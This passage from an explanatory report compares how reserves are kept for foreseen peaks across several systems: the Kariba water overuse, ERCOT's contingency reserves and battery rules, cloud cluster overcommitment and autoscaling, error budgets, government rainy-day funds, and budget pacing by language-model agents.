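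Draper and Lund's work on hedging suggests how much damage the delay may have done. To stay within its allocation, the station would have had to run about 15 percent below its actual rate all year, but instead it faced a complete halt for the last 36 days. If each day's damage grows with the square of the lost output, the halt does more than four times as much damage as the steady cut. If damage is proportional to lost output, the halt does less damage to Zimbabwe, equivalent to 36 days of lost production instead of 55, but only because the country also used 1.39 billion cubic metres of water beyond its share.

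Damage that grows with the square of the shortfall is more plausible for a country that depends so much on one station, since a complete halt would reach hospitals and factories that a small cut could spare. But saving water in June would have meant generating less electricity that month, and Zimbabwe was already short of power. Bizcommunity, which carried a Reuters report on the order, noted that the country had suffered acute power shortages for years because of successive droughts and ageing coal plants. These problems help explain why the company drew so heavily on the lake, but the overuse was still harmful because it used up a buffer that Zambia also needed.

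### Would a larger reserve have helped?

At Kariba, more water in the lake would have directly reduced the shortage. In Texas, another 1,000 MW could have prevented the emergency if it had been north of the congested line, but in the south ERCOT would have held it back along with the generation it was already restricting. Buying more reserve from generators that overstated their spare capacity would have raised the displayed reserve without adding much power.

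California needed more supply in the evening, but the day-ahead market could have exported some of that extra supply too. Extra capacity protects customers only if the process that schedules it is also set up to hold it back. In the earlier example, if utilities still bid for only 94 MW, another 5 MW of supply would raise the apparent surplus from 9 MW to 14 MW. If the software exported all 14 MW, the shortage the next day would still be 9 MW.

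Measurement errors can cost the battery owner just as much. Suppose the owner should hold 92 MWh in reserve and the gauge shows that amount, but the battery holds only 77 MWh. The chance of running short at the peak rises from 1.6 percent to about 13 percent, and the expected shortage cost from $440 to about $4,800 a day. Every record based on the gauge would still make the owner's decision look right.

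Random errors are easier to handle. If the gauge is right on average but its errors have a standard deviation of 10 MWh, the owner can combine this uncertainty with the uncertainty in the need:

√(15² + 10²) ≈ 18 MWh.

The best reserve is then 60 + 2.14 × 18, or about 99 MWh on the gauge. This method does not work for a gauge that consistently reads too high, because the owner has to know the size of the error to correct for it. That requires a separate measurement, such as the energy the battery delivers in a full test discharge.

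## Can a reserve be too large or too hard to use?

A reserve of the right size can still be expensive if nobody is allowed to use it when conditions change. Suppose the battery owner is holding 92 MWh for the evening when the price jumps to $1,000 per MWh at 4 pm, while the forecast for the peak stays the same. By Littlewood's rule, the owner should keep 73 MWh and sell the other 19 for $19,000. The sale adds about $7,600 to the expected shortage cost, so the owner gains about $11,400, which they would miss if they had locked the reserve until 6 pm.

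Texas ran into this problem on a large scale in 2023.

### Reserves outside the energy market

After Winter Storm Uri in 2021, ERCOT raised its average operating reserves from about 4,000 MW to 7,000 MW. According to Potomac Economics, which monitors the Texas market for the state's regulator, the extra reserves were expensive to buy but hardly affected energy prices. They could respond within 30 minutes, and the energy market could still use them.

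In June 2023 ERCOT added the ERCOT Contingency Reserve Service, the ten-minute reserve that it released before the emergency of 6 September. Total reserves rose by only another 1,000 MW, but ten-minute reserves nearly doubled in many hours, and the energy market could not use them until an operator released them. Every five minutes, ERCOT's dispatch software calculates the cheapest way to meet demand from the plants available to it. On a hot evening, the software could therefore run out of available plants while a large reserve, mostly offline gas turbines and batteries, sat unused. The price could then reach $5,000 per MWh.

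Potomac Economics calls these events artificial shortages. It bases this on a supplement that Texas added to the energy price when reserves ran low. The supplement depended on the chance of having to cut customers off and the value of lost load. It averaged a little over $1 per MWh in 2023, down from more than $6 in 2022, which suggests that reserves were plentiful during most of the summer's price spikes. The comparison is partly circular, since the new reserve counted towards the total and pushed the supplement down, but the capacity did exist and the energy market could not use it.

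### Where the $12 billion comes from

Potomac Economics, the market monitor, estimated the effect on prices by rerunning ERCOT's dispatch software with 75 percent of the withheld contingency reserve available. Actual prices from June to December averaged about twice the recalculated ones. The monitor then multiplied the price difference in each period by that period's demand, which gave a total of more than $12 billion by the end of November.

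Customers paid less than $12 billion because, on average, less than 20 percent of demand was directly exposed to real-time prices. Suppliers had bought most of their power in advance or owned power plants. The monitor warned that customers would pay more over time, since high real-time prices raise the price of new contracts. The $12 billion also mostly measures money that moves from buyers to sellers rather than wasted fuel.

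The rerun may overstate the effect, because prices would have risen again later if some of the released reserve was in batteries that would have run down during the afternoon. But even if the estimate is double the true figure, the effect would still be billions of dollars.

Potomac Economics also calculated whether the reserve was worth buying. It used ERCOT's data on generation and forecast errors to simulate the period from 10 June to 31 August with and without the contingency reserve. The reserve protected against chances of losing load that were at most about 0.2 percent. At an assumed cost of $20,000 per MWh of lost load, the reserve was worth $12 million, but ERCOT had paid $608 million for it. The reserve would have broken even only if each lost MWh cost about $1 million, 28 times Brattle's estimate of that cost.

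This kind of simulation probably misses some real dangers. A congested power line and reserves that did not respond helped cause the emergency six days after the study period ended, and neither is a forecast error. Such risks make the reserve worth more than $12 million, but its value would have to be fifty times as high to justify the cost.

### Does releasing a reserve use it up?

ERCOT defended its approach in New Project Media's *POLICY*, saying that what the monitor called artificial scarcity was "simply a consequence of maintaining operating reserves" and that releasing the contingency reserve too often would put reliability at risk. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2024) gives a more specific reason, which is that operators need capacity that can help restore the grid's frequency within NERC's limits. ERCOT therefore planned to hold back some of the reserve even during a release, and to release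 the rest in small blocks.

Potomac Economics (2024) replied in a filing to the regulator that a release normally moves a reserve to other plants without using it up. For example, if ten plants are running at full output and a 100 MW standby turbine starts, the ten plants can together reduce their output by 100 MW, which becomes the new reserve. This reserve is better because running plants can respond at once, while an offline turbine needs ten minutes and sometimes fails to start. In the tight periods the monitor examined, a release moved the reserve to about seven plants on average, and in most cases those plants could produce the full amount again within ten minutes.

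This argument fails when meeting demand takes the turbine's output as well as everything the other plants can produce. It is also weaker for batteries, because releasing them early can drain them. The monitor named batteries as one of the two main sources of contingency reserve, but its illustration does not distinguish them from turbines.

### A release rule that waited for a shortage

Woodfin's list shows 24 releases of the reserve between 1 August and 15 September 2023, so the monitor overstated when it described 2023 in *NPRR Comments* (2024) as a year in which "there was no deployment". The high prices in those months suggest that many releases were too late or too small.

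ERCOT's *ECRS Manual Deployment Triggers* (2024) proposed a fixed rule under which operators could release the reserve once the dispatch software had been at least 40 MW short of demand for ten minutes in a row. Pablo Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive, argued that companies could plan around a known trigger, whereas control-room staff would otherwise decide case by case. Owners would have to offer the released energy at no less than $750 per MWh, a compromise between the $1,000 that generators wanted and the $100 that consumer groups wanted. ERCOT said this price floor reflected the value of the reserve given up.

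The monitor objected that this rule allowed ERCOT to release reserves only after the shortage they should have prevented. The software sets a penalty price as soon as supply falls short, so the price would spike before any reserve arrived. The monitor instead wanted ERCOT to release a block of perhaps 500 MW whenever its software forecast a shortfall ten minutes ahead. It also pointed out that generators, who profit from price spikes, had shaped the proposal and voted for it unanimously, while consumers had voted against it.

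To compare the options, the monitor reran 2023 under different rules:

- ERCOT's actual practice produced $12.5 billion in excess market costs.
- The proposed trigger with the $750 floor would have produced $5.7 billion.
- The same trigger with a $100 floor would still have produced more than $3.6 billion.

Most of the remaining cost therefore came from waiting for a shortage, and less from the price floor, which drew most of the criticism.

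On 25 July 2024 the regulator rejected the proposal. RTO Insider's *Texas Commission Rejects ECRS Rule Change* (2024) reports that the regulator dropped the floor but kept the trigger. ERCOT's *Minutes of the Technical Advisory Committee (TAC) Meeting* (2024) record that operators would use the trigger from 1 August.

Excess costs fell to almost $1 billion in 2024, according to Potomac Economics' *2024 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (2025). Average energy prices, excluding supplements, fell by 52 percent while gas prices fell by only 14 percent, and Potomac Economics attributes more than three-quarters of the drop to fewer artificial shortages. The trigger accounts for only part of these declines, because it applied for five months of the year, and 2024 also had milder weather and 12.5 GW of new solar and storage.

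Taking a reserve back can also cause a shortage. On 20 August 2024 ERCOT mistakenly recalled 2,000 MW of contingency reserve instead of 500 MW while supply was already falling short. Prices rose above $5,000 per MWh, and Grid Monitor's *Meeting Summary* puts the total market impact at about $3.5 million.

### How full must a battery be?

In December 2022 ERCOT began requiring batteries to start every hour with enough charge to deliver their promised reserve for its full duration. In an example from Energy-Storage.news' *Revised ERCOT state-of-charge rules ‘an improvement’ but still impact availability* (2023), a battery that promised 10 MW of contingency reserve, which then had a two-hour requirement, had to hold 20 MWh.

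If this battery can store only 20 MWh and has promised the reserve from 6 to 8 pm, the rule requires it to be full at 6 and still full at 7, even though the remaining hour will use at most half of its charge. Gridmatic, a company that trades power for battery owners, complained that the rule limited what batteries could supply at peak demand, when the grid most needed them. In October 2023 ERCOT's board backed a revised proposal, NPRR 1186, that required only one hour of charge, or 10 MWh in this example.

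One hour of stored energy may be too little for a battery held in reserve. On both 17 August and 6 September 2023, ERCOT kept the contingency reserve released for about six hours. A released battery is available but doesn't necessarily run the whole time. Even so, a battery with one hour of energy could be empty long before the release ends.

The revised proposal also set compliance requirements for a battery's state of charge, so an owner could face a penalty even if its battery had not failed to deliver. APA, an industry group, objected to these "pre-performance penalties". Battery owners also complained that ERCOT did not monitor other plants' fuel supplies in this way. ERCOT was concerned because some batteries had failed to deliver reserves they had sold, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Texas BESS reliability issue is ‘not over’ for ERCOT despite NPRR 1186* (2024). David Miller of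 Gridmatic said in the article that the existing penalties were so low that owners were better off paying them occasionally. His remark supports ERCOT's view that the incentives were too weak, but ERCOT could also have asked for higher penalties for actual failures, which would have treated all plants alike.

On 18 January 2024 the Public Utility Commission of Texas voted unanimously to send the proposal back. Its *Order Remanding ERCOT Nodal Protocol Revision Request 1186* (2024) removed the paragraph on compliance. Utility Dive reported that the regulators feared the rules would slow the growth of batteries, and quoted Commissioner Lori Cobos as saying that Texas would need every megawatt of fast, flexible capacity as soon as possible. In *PUCT Remand of NPRR1186* (2024), ERCOT staff asked the board to accept the change. According to ERCOT, the commission approved the amended version on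 11 April. ERCOT could then see more clearly how much charge batteries held, but it could not penalise owners for low charge alone.

### Energy or reserve, every five minutes

ERCOT had described both proposals as temporary measures until it could redesign the market. The new design, real-time co-optimisation, began on 5 December 2025. Drake (2026), in *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program*, explains that companies previously took on their reserve obligations the day before and assigned them to particular plants, and the dispatch software then optimised only energy. The software now allocates each plant's capacity between energy and reserve every five minutes.

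The software converts reserve into energy without an operator having to release it. It uses a demand curve for each type of reserve, which gives the value of one more megawatt of that reserve and rises as the reserve shrinks. Suppose energy is worth $300 per MWh and the last megawatt of contingency reserve is worth $100. The software turns reserve into energy until the two values are equal, perhaps at $220 after 400 MW. This is the same condition as in Draper and Lund's work on reservoirs.

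The software also accounts for a battery's state of charge. Ragsdale (2025), in *Real-Time Co-Optimization + Batteries*, lists how long a battery must be able to sustain each reserve: one hour for contingency reserve, four hours for non-spinning reserve, and half an hour for regulation and most responsive reserve. If a battery holds 20 MWh and can deliver 20 MW, all 20 MW can count as contingency reserve but only 5 MW as non-spinning reserve. Owners used to be responsible for keeping enough charge. Under the new design, a battery that is too empty doesn't receive a reserve award in real time.

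The calculation compares the current value of energy and reserve without considering what the energy would be worth later, so an owner who wants to save charge for 8 pm has to ask a high price at 4 pm. Potomac Economics therefore recommends a further redesign so that the software plans over several intervals and includes the value of saved charge.

Some owners saw a new risk of selling more evening reserve than their batteries could provide, because the day-ahead market doesn't check a battery's charge. Aaron Zubaty, who runs the battery developer Eolian, feared that the software might discharge a battery for energy and leave too little for a reserve sold the day before. Spector's *Texas’ energy market redesign could leave battery developers in limbo* reports that he stopped offering day-ahead reserves from the batteries he operates without long-term contracts. On the first day of the new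 market, the day-ahead price of non-spinning reserve reached nearly $78, compared with $25 on a similar day that week. ERCOT replied to the concerns that owners could include the risk in their offers.

The high prices did not last through the following days. Drake reported that, by March, batteries were supplying a larger share of contingency reserve than before the change and a slightly smaller share of non-spinning reserve. This is roughly what one would expect from the one-hour and four-hour requirements, and it is evidence against the feared general withdrawal of batteries.

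### A storm that fell short of its forecast

The new market's first severe weather came in January 2026. According to ESS News' *Winter Storm Fern*, the day-ahead forecast was for demand above 85 GW, but actual demand reached only 75.6 GW. Day-ahead reserve prices averaged $107 per MW per hour on 26 January, and the price of contingency reserve reached $1,000 at 8 am. In the market's first two months, reserves consistently cost less in real time than in the day-ahead market.

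Demand came in more than 9 GW below the forecast, so the storm is weak evidence of how the market would handle a real shortage.

Cheaper reserves can mean lower earnings for the people who build them. Olivier Beaufils of Aurora Energy Research told ESS News that some batteries had earned more than half of their yearly margin on the ten most expensive days. He expected the new market to reduce battery earnings slightly but not to change the overall case for building batteries in Texas. ERCOT (2025) had projected wholesale market savings of more than $1 billion a year, part of which would otherwise have gone to plant and battery owners.

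### Battery energy missing from the plan

Before an evening when power supply is expected to be tight, ERCOT also has to decide whether to start more power plants. A program called reliability unit commitment compares expected supply with expected demand and recommends plants to start. For batteries, it uses the battery operators' plans, which state how much charge each battery will have at the start of every hour. If a plan shows 50 MWh at both 8 pm and 9 pm, the program treats the battery as supplying no energy in between.

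Skiles (2026), in *Impact of Energy Storage Resource (ESR) State of Charge (SOC)*, found that many companies submitted flat plans like this, although their batteries then discharged heavily in the evening. He studied three days in May 2026:

| Day | Planned fall in charge, 7–10 pm | Actual fall | Largest shortage calculated | Capacity recommended for 8–9 pm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May | 6.2 GWh | 16.6 GWh | 2,400 MW | 2,700 MW |
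| 12 May | 7.8 GWh | 18.5 GWh | 6,700 MW | 8,400 MW |
| 28 May | 7.1 GWh | 17.7 GWh | 5,200 MW | 4,600 MW, every unit available |

On each day the plans left out more than 10 GWh, or about 3,500 MW throughout the three hours. The program sets the cost of each MWh of shortage at $5 million, about 140 times Brattle's value of lost load, so it recommends almost any plant that could help, however expensive.

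When Skiles replaced the plans with the batteries' actual charge, all the recommendations for 9 May disappeared and those for the other two days fell substantially. He also tested another suspected cause, the energy batteries were assumed to use when providing reserves, but setting it to zero made little difference.

Nobody knew the actual charge in advance, and it partly reflects extra plants that operators had started. Skiles also chose these days because the problem occurred on them, so they do not show how common it is. But the error was so large and so similar on all three days that better plans should remove much of it. ERCOT said it would review the flat plans with the companies and consider changing its tools or rules if the plans did not improve.

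The error on these evenings was the opposite of the one on 6 September 2023, when the control-room display overstated the reserve. An operator who added 3,500 MW of battery supply to correct for the flat plans would run short on an evening when the batteries did stay full.

### Is Texas still holding too much?

McDonald (2026), Potomac Economics' director of monitoring for the Texas electricity market, argues in *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* that ERCOT's reserve is too large. Physical responsive capability averaged about 5,000 MW from 2016 to 2022 and more than 11,000 MW in 2025, and it has not fallen below 3,000 MW since 2023. The price supplement for low reserves averaged only 2 cents per MWh in 2025. New solar plants and batteries account for most of the increase in capability, but ERCOT has also raised the amount of reserve it buys.

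McDonald traces these purchases to several cautious assumptions. ERCOT aims to avoid early warnings of low reserves as well as power cuts, and it discounts both battery capacity and spare output that plants have not sold as reserve. It also orders plants to start far more often than it did before 2021. These orders totaled between 202 and 613 plant-hours a year from 2017 to 2020, and have totaled thousands a year since.

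The contingency reserve drew criticism in 2023 because the market could not use it, which raised energy prices. McDonald now argues that excess reserves lower energy prices, which weakens the incentive to build the plants that Texas will need later.

McDonald reports that ERCOT responds that physical responsive capability is the wrong measure because it counts what could respond at a given moment, while wind and solar output can fall and batteries can run out. The measure also includes plants that run only because ERCOT ordered them to. McDonald replies that serious risks like these would show up as shortages, which have become rare, and that a surplus remained in 2025 even after he adjusted for ERCOT's interventions.

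Rare shortages are weak evidence that a reserve is too large, because a reserve is meant to prevent shortages. McDonald also finds that ERCOT buys well beyond the point where more reserve noticeably lowers the chance of power cuts, which is more direct evidence of whether the last megawatts are worth their cost. ERCOT's point about batteries is still reasonable, and McDonald himself calls inaccurate forecasts of battery charge a legitimate and growing challenge when ERCOT decides which plants to start.

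## How do computing clusters and budgets keep room for a foreseen rush?

Operators of large computing clusters promise more capacity than they own, whereas Texas buys reserves that it rarely uses. Customers ask for enough processors to cover their busiest moment but use far fewer most of the time, so an operator can sell some of the unused capacity again, which engineers call overcommitment. *Affinity Tailor* (2026) describes this as normal practice on systems such as Borg, which assigns work to Google's machines.

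### When every task is busy at once

Suppose a machine has 100 cores, and each task uses 10 cores for half the day and 2 for the other half. An operator who sets aside 10 cores per task can host 10 tasks. If half the tasks are busy by day and half by night, each day-night pair needs only 12 cores at any moment, so the machine can host 16 tasks and run at 96 percent of capacity around the clock. Every task gets the cores it needs, even though the operator has promised 160 in total.

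If all 16 tasks are busy at 9 am, they will need 160 cores, more than the machine has. The operator has to go back to 10 tasks, and the machine's average use falls to 60 percent. The whole saving came from tasks peaking at different times, so it disappears when they all peak together.

Real workloads show a similar gap. *CloudCons* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used records from three cloud companies to simulate packing work onto as few machines as possible. Utilisation was above 92 percent on the Huawei and Azure data. On one set of Google data, where demand was low overnight and high in the afternoon, it stayed at about 64 percent with most forecasting methods.

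Overcommitment also works for memory. A French research computing centre had allocated 95 percent of its memory while jobs used only 50 percent, according to *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026). The centre now allocates slightly more memory than it has. It rarely runs out because users overestimate their needs and their jobs peak at different times.

### Predicting a machine's peak

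Borg's older method was to assume that tasks would never use more than a fixed share of the resources they requested. *Take it to the Limit* (Bashir, Deng and colleagues, 2021) proposed predicting the peak of each machine's total use instead. On a typical Google machine, the sum of the tasks' individual peaks was almost 50 percent higher than the machine's actual peak.

One predictor takes the machine's recent average use and adds a few standard deviations. If 100 tasks each have a standard deviation of 0.2 cores and vary independently, the standard deviation of their total is 2 cores, so a margin of three standard deviations is 6 cores. If the tasks rise and fall together, three standard deviations is 60 cores. A second predictor adds up a high percentile of each task's use. The version that Google tested used whichever prediction was higher.

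Bashir and colleagues counted a violation whenever a prediction fell below the peak that followed. A violation doesn't always cause a shortage, but each extra percentage point in a machine's violation rate was associated with about 14 percent longer waits for a processor in the worst 1 percent of cases. In a month-long trial on about 24,000 machines, the new method freed more than 16 percent of promised capacity with slightly fewer violations than the old rule, which freed more than 10 percent. The work done on those machines rose by about 6 percent, which is a better measure of the benefit than the capacity predicted to be free.

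The predictor kept only ten hours of history for each task. At 8 am, that history starts at 10 pm the night before, so it contains nothing from the previous morning's rush. The predictor performed well overall, but an operator who knows a rush is coming should add that information separately.

Reidys, Zardoshti and colleagues (2025) studied more than a million virtual machines, which are simulated computers that customers rent. The machines' peaks in demand were spread evenly over the day and usually came back at the same hours. Microsoft's method, *Coach*, therefore places machines that are busy at noon on the same server as others that are busy at night. Each machine gets a guaranteed share of memory and draws the rest from a common pool.

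In simulations, Coach created 16 percent more capacity than a method that ignored the time of day, while processor contention rose by 1 percent and memory problems stayed below 1 percent. A more aggressive setting added another 9 percent but caused 2 percent more memory problems. The two gains compound to about 26 percent, matching the paper's headline figure, which therefore probably describes the riskier setting.

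A more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily give a safer margin, because accuracy scores average over all hours and a packing plan fails at the busiest ones. On the Google data with the shared daily peak, Zhang and colleagues found that AutoETS, an old statistical method, led to overloads in 3.8 percent of time steps. TimesFM, a large pretrained model with the best average accuracy on that data, led to overloads in 11.8 percent, though it also packed the machines slightly more tightly.

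Operators can compensate by planning for a higher percentile of the forecast, in line with the newsvendor's critical ratio. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, planning for the median never kept overloads below 1 percent, but planning for the 80th percentile did with a few forecasting methods.

### Capacity that takes minutes to arrive

A cluster can also add machines, but they take time to start. *Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving* (Liu and Hu, 2026) reports that a new copy of a language model takes two to ten minutes to start because the server must load many gigabytes of data. If a rush requires one more server every minute and each takes three minutes to start, an operator who orders servers only when they are needed will stay three servers short until the rush stops growing.

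Liu and Hu's remedy is to estimate how fast demand is rising and order enough servers for the moment when they will be ready. They added one feature at a time in a simulation and counted the requests that waited more than two seconds for the start of an answer:

| Method | Late answers | Average servers |
|---|---|---|
| React to the number of requests | 52.5% | 2.1 |
| React to the amount of text | 20.9% | 4.8 |
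| Also look ahead by the start-up time | 1.4% | 9.9 |
| Also add a margin for forecast errors | 0.5% | 9.5 |
| Keep 8 servers throughout, chosen with hindsight | 0.2% | 8.0 |

Looking ahead brought the largest improvement, but it also doubled the number of servers, so some of the gain came from extra capacity. On a real cluster where new servers took a minute to start, it cut late answers from 63.5 to 3.7 percent. It ordered new servers about 45 seconds into the test, while the reactive system ordered them at about 90 seconds.

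The fixed choice of eight servers had the fewest late answers and used fewer servers than either method that looked ahead. An operator who knows the timing and approximate size of a peak can get close to this result by starting servers on a schedule. AWS's *AGENTREL01-BP05 Implement adaptive provisioning* recommends this for AI agents, so that if demand jumps every Monday at 9 am, the extra capacity is already running by then.

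Operators can also move demand away from the peak. From 13 to 28 March 2026, Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) doubled most users' limits outside 8 am to 2 pm Eastern time on weekdays, which gave people a reason to postpone work that could wait.

### Slack's first working day of 2021

Slack, the workplace messaging service, goes from its quietest period of the year to one of its busiest days on the first Monday after the holidays. Its own servers had always handled the jump. On 4 January 2021, according to Slack (2021), the weak point was an Amazon-managed network hub that was supposed to grow automatically but grew too slowly and began to lose data. At 7 am Pacific time, a small hourly surge from automatic reminders then brought the service down.

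Slack's automatic scaling first made the shortage worse. Its servers were waiting for replies over the failing network, so their processors were less busy, and the scaling program removed some of them. The program then tried to add 1,200 servers in about 15 minutes because so many worker threads were occupied. The service that sets up new servers reached a limit on open files and an Amazon quota. Most of the new servers never became usable, but they still counted towards the maximum number allowed, which blocked replacements.

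Slack was working again by about 9:15, though slowly. Amazon's engineers had to enlarge the hub manually, and the network returned to normal by 10:40.

Slack, like Texas in 2023, had spare capacity that it could not fully use. Its limit on server numbers was several times its normal peak need, but the hub and the set-up service could not support an expansion of that size. For the next year, Slack planned to test the set-up service regularly under heavy load and to ask Amazon to enlarge the hub before the end of the holidays.

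An operator can prepare for a rush when its date is known. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) describes two outages that were "capacity failures at their core", but they followed rapid growth, with monthly commits (saved changes to code) doubling since April, and could not have been predicted from a calendar.

### Long jobs and interruptible work

Unused server time can't be saved for later, but a job accepted today may still be running at the peak. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs) and will need 300 of them for a product launch in ten days. Jobs that finish before the launch can use all 1,000, but those that will still be running then should get no more than 700.

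This rule depends on knowing how long jobs will run, and the rare long ones matter a great deal. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined a cluster of 10,365 GPUs in which one job in ten ran for at least 6.4 hours and one in a hundred for at least 19.8 days. In Reidys and colleagues' data, virtual machines that lasted more than a day made up only 28 percent of the total but accounted for about 96 percent of processor time.

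Preemptible capacity lets an operator keep a reserve without leaving the machines idle. Customers pay 60 to 90 percent less and accept that the operator may stop their work when more important work arrives, often with about 30 seconds' notice. This could also ease a conflict at supercomputing centres. *Interactive and Urgent HPC* (2026) reports that keeping machines free for urgent work there clashes with the expectation that such expensive equipment should always be busy.

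Low-priority customers bear the burden of making room for the peak. In the cluster that Duan and colleagues studied, the operator stopped 2.3 percent of preemptible jobs in quiet hours and as many as 93.5 percent during the late-morning peak. A job that has not saved its progress must start again, so much of the apparently useful work done before the peak may be wasted.

Duan and colleagues' system forecasts high-priority demand and limits the number of preemptible jobs before the rush. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 GPUs, and high-priority work is forecast to need an average of 600 at its busiest point in the next four hours, with a standard deviation of 50. The operator can then offer 318 GPUs to preemptible jobs for four hours, with a 95 percent chance of not needing them back sooner. If the forecast average is 900 instead, the operator can offer only 18. In production, the system cut interruptions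 by 33 percent and waiting times for preemptible jobs by 44 percent, and increased the share of GPUs in use by customers.

### Error budgets

Site reliability engineering, a way of running online services that Google developed, gives each service an error budget, which is the amount of failure it is allowed. A service that promises to work 99.9 percent of the time may fail for 0.1 percent of a 30-day month, or about 43 minutes. Developers use this budget to release new features quickly, since each release may break something. When the budget runs out, they release only urgent fixes until the service is reliable enough again.

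Agreeing on the rule in advance saves developers and operations staff from having the same argument after every failure. But a simple error budget doesn't account for when demand will peak. A team with 40 minutes left on the eve of its busiest day is still allowed to release a risky change, and a shutdown as long as Slack's, about two and a quarter hours, would use up three months of its budget. Counting failed requests instead of minutes helps, because a minute of downtime at the peak then uses up more of the budget. A team can also set aside part of the budget for the peak or ban releases just before it.

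Leaving an error budget unspent can cause problems too. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* describes Chubby, an internal service that failed so rarely that other teams built products that could not work without it. When Chubby had been too reliable in a quarter, its engineers briefly shut it down to reveal those products.

### Rainy-day funds

Governments put money in rainy-day funds in good years because tax revenue falls in recessions just as more people need help. Recessions don't have known dates, but the need for money during one is predictable. The funds' rules usually specify when a government must deposit money and how it may withdraw it.

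A constitutional amendment that voters approved in 2014 requires California to set aside 1.5 percent of its general revenue each year, plus part of its capital gains taxes when they are unusually high. Until 2030, the state must split this money between a reserve fund and debt repayment. Legislators can withdraw from the fund only after the governor declares a budget emergency, and they can normally take no more than half of it in the first year. Mandatory deposits stop when the fund reaches 10 percent of general tax revenue.

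Analysts use stress tests to estimate how large a fund should be. They choose a recession, calculate the lost revenue and extra spending, and compare the total with the savings. Utah's budget analysts do this regularly for recessions of different severity.

Suppose a state collects $40 billion a year. A recession cuts revenue by 8 percent in the first year and 5 percent in the second, and adds $0.6 billion a year to health spending. The shortfalls are $3.8 billion and $2.6 billion, for a total of 16 percent of annual revenue. A fund with 10 percent holds only $4 billion, so the state must also decide when to spend it:

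- If it covers the whole first shortfall, it will have to cut $2.4 billion in the second year.
- If it can spend only half the fund each year, it will have to cut $1.8 billion and then $0.6 billion.
- If it spends $2.6 billion in the first year, the cuts will be $1.2 billion in both years.

If the harm grows with the square of the cuts, equal cuts are best, as in Draper and Lund's work on reservoirs. Compared with equal cuts, the half-and-half rule does about 25 percent more harm, and spending early does twice as much. But if the recession ends after one year, the half-and-half rule will have forced $1.8 billion of cuts while $2 billion went unspent.

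Texas left much of its rainy-day fund unused after the 2007–2009 recession. In 2011 legislators took about $3 billion from it to finish the current budget but left about $6 billion in it, while cutting school funding for the next two years by about $5 billion. California, by contrast, planned to withdraw about $12 billion across its 2024 and 2025 budgets to close deficits when the country was not in recession, leaving less for the next recession.

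Neither decision was clearly a mistake given what legislators knew at the time. In Texas, nobody could be sure the recovery would last, and California's deficits were real. Federal aid makes such decisions harder to judge. California took $7.8 billion from its fund in 2020, and within a year federal money and a quick recovery had given it a large surplus.

### Pacing tokens and tool calls

A language-model agent may have a fixed allowance for a task, such as 100 tool calls or a certain number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A simple pacing rule divides what remains by the number of stages left. This works if every stage needs about the same amount. If a task has ten stages and the last needs 40 of the 100 calls, an even pace leaves only 10 for it. To keep 40 calls for the last stage, the agent should use fewer than seven in each earlier one.

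*Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (2026) therefore measures spending against a baseline schedule. Its algorithm pauses spending when it gets too far ahead of the schedule, and also guards against spending too little at first and then a lot in a short time. Kariba South's annual water allocation had no such schedule, so the station could use its water too quickly for months.

Pacing can also waste queries. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (2026) compared a fixed threshold for looking up outside information with a pacing threshold, which loosened when the agent had plenty of its allowance left. On a benchmark called PM-Bench, at one of the larger budgets, the pacing agent made 112 queries on average and the fixed-threshold agent made 91, with the same quality. On another benchmark, pacing improved accuracy and used less than half a query more. Having allowance left justifies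 another query only if that query is likely to help.

Some agents barely change their behavior when they are allowed more tool calls. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per task whether its limit was 30 or 100 tool calls, and its accuracy hardly changed. It stopped once it had found a plausible answer, so it left most of the larger allowance unused.

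An agent can't pace itself well without some idea of how much it will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, could estimate this on puzzles, web research, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They recorded each agent working without a limit, then replayed the run and asked the same model at every step how much more it would need, or whether the task had become impossible.

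In all four settings, all five models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. They usually detected failure only in the last fifth. Agents that completed more tasks made only slightly better estimates.

Stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs. It also ended some runs that would have succeeded, which lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether the saved tokens justify the lost successes depends on the value of a finished task. The experiment measured forecasts rather than spending decisions, so a model that estimated badly might still have slowed down under a real limit.

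Developers can also train agents to stay within a budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes a penalty that the training program adjusts according to how often the agent overspends, with a permitted rate of 5 percent. This limits how often the agent overspends, but not by how much. Another penalty in the same work rises with the size of the excess, but it stops rising once the agent has used twice its budget, so the agent has no further reason to stop after that.

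## How well do language-model agents manage reserves on their own?

A language-model agent running the battery could fail in four ways, each of which needs a different remedy. It might not know that the battery cannot recharge before the peak, or might never check the charge. It might have the facts but get the arithmetic wrong. It might work out at 3 pm that it should hold 92 MWh, then agree at 4 pm to a sale that leaves 70 MWh. Or it might undervalue stored energy and decide from the start to hold only 70 MWh.

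Most of the evidence comes from simulated businesses, in which an agent makes hundreds of linked decisions about stock, staff or cash. Researchers do not yet seem to have published a test that measures how much an agent keeps in reserve when it knows that one large peak is coming but is unsure how large it will be. *PeakBench* (2026) is about peaks that agents create themselves by starting more tool calls at once than the available resources can support. Agents that planned a task in a sensible order could still overload the system. Providing resource data beforehand helped some models more than others, so missing knowledge was only part of the problem.

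### A rental shop with bookings to keep

Equipment rental is closer to a known peak, because every booking commits some of the shop's stock for a known date. In *OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), seven models ran a simulated outdoor-equipment shop in Beijing for 200 days. The shop opened with 3,000 yuan in cash and 27 items. About 1,100 customers asked to reserve equipment during the season, and others walked in and took what was available. The simulation capped the money tied up in equipment, so an agent often had to sell one item before buying another.

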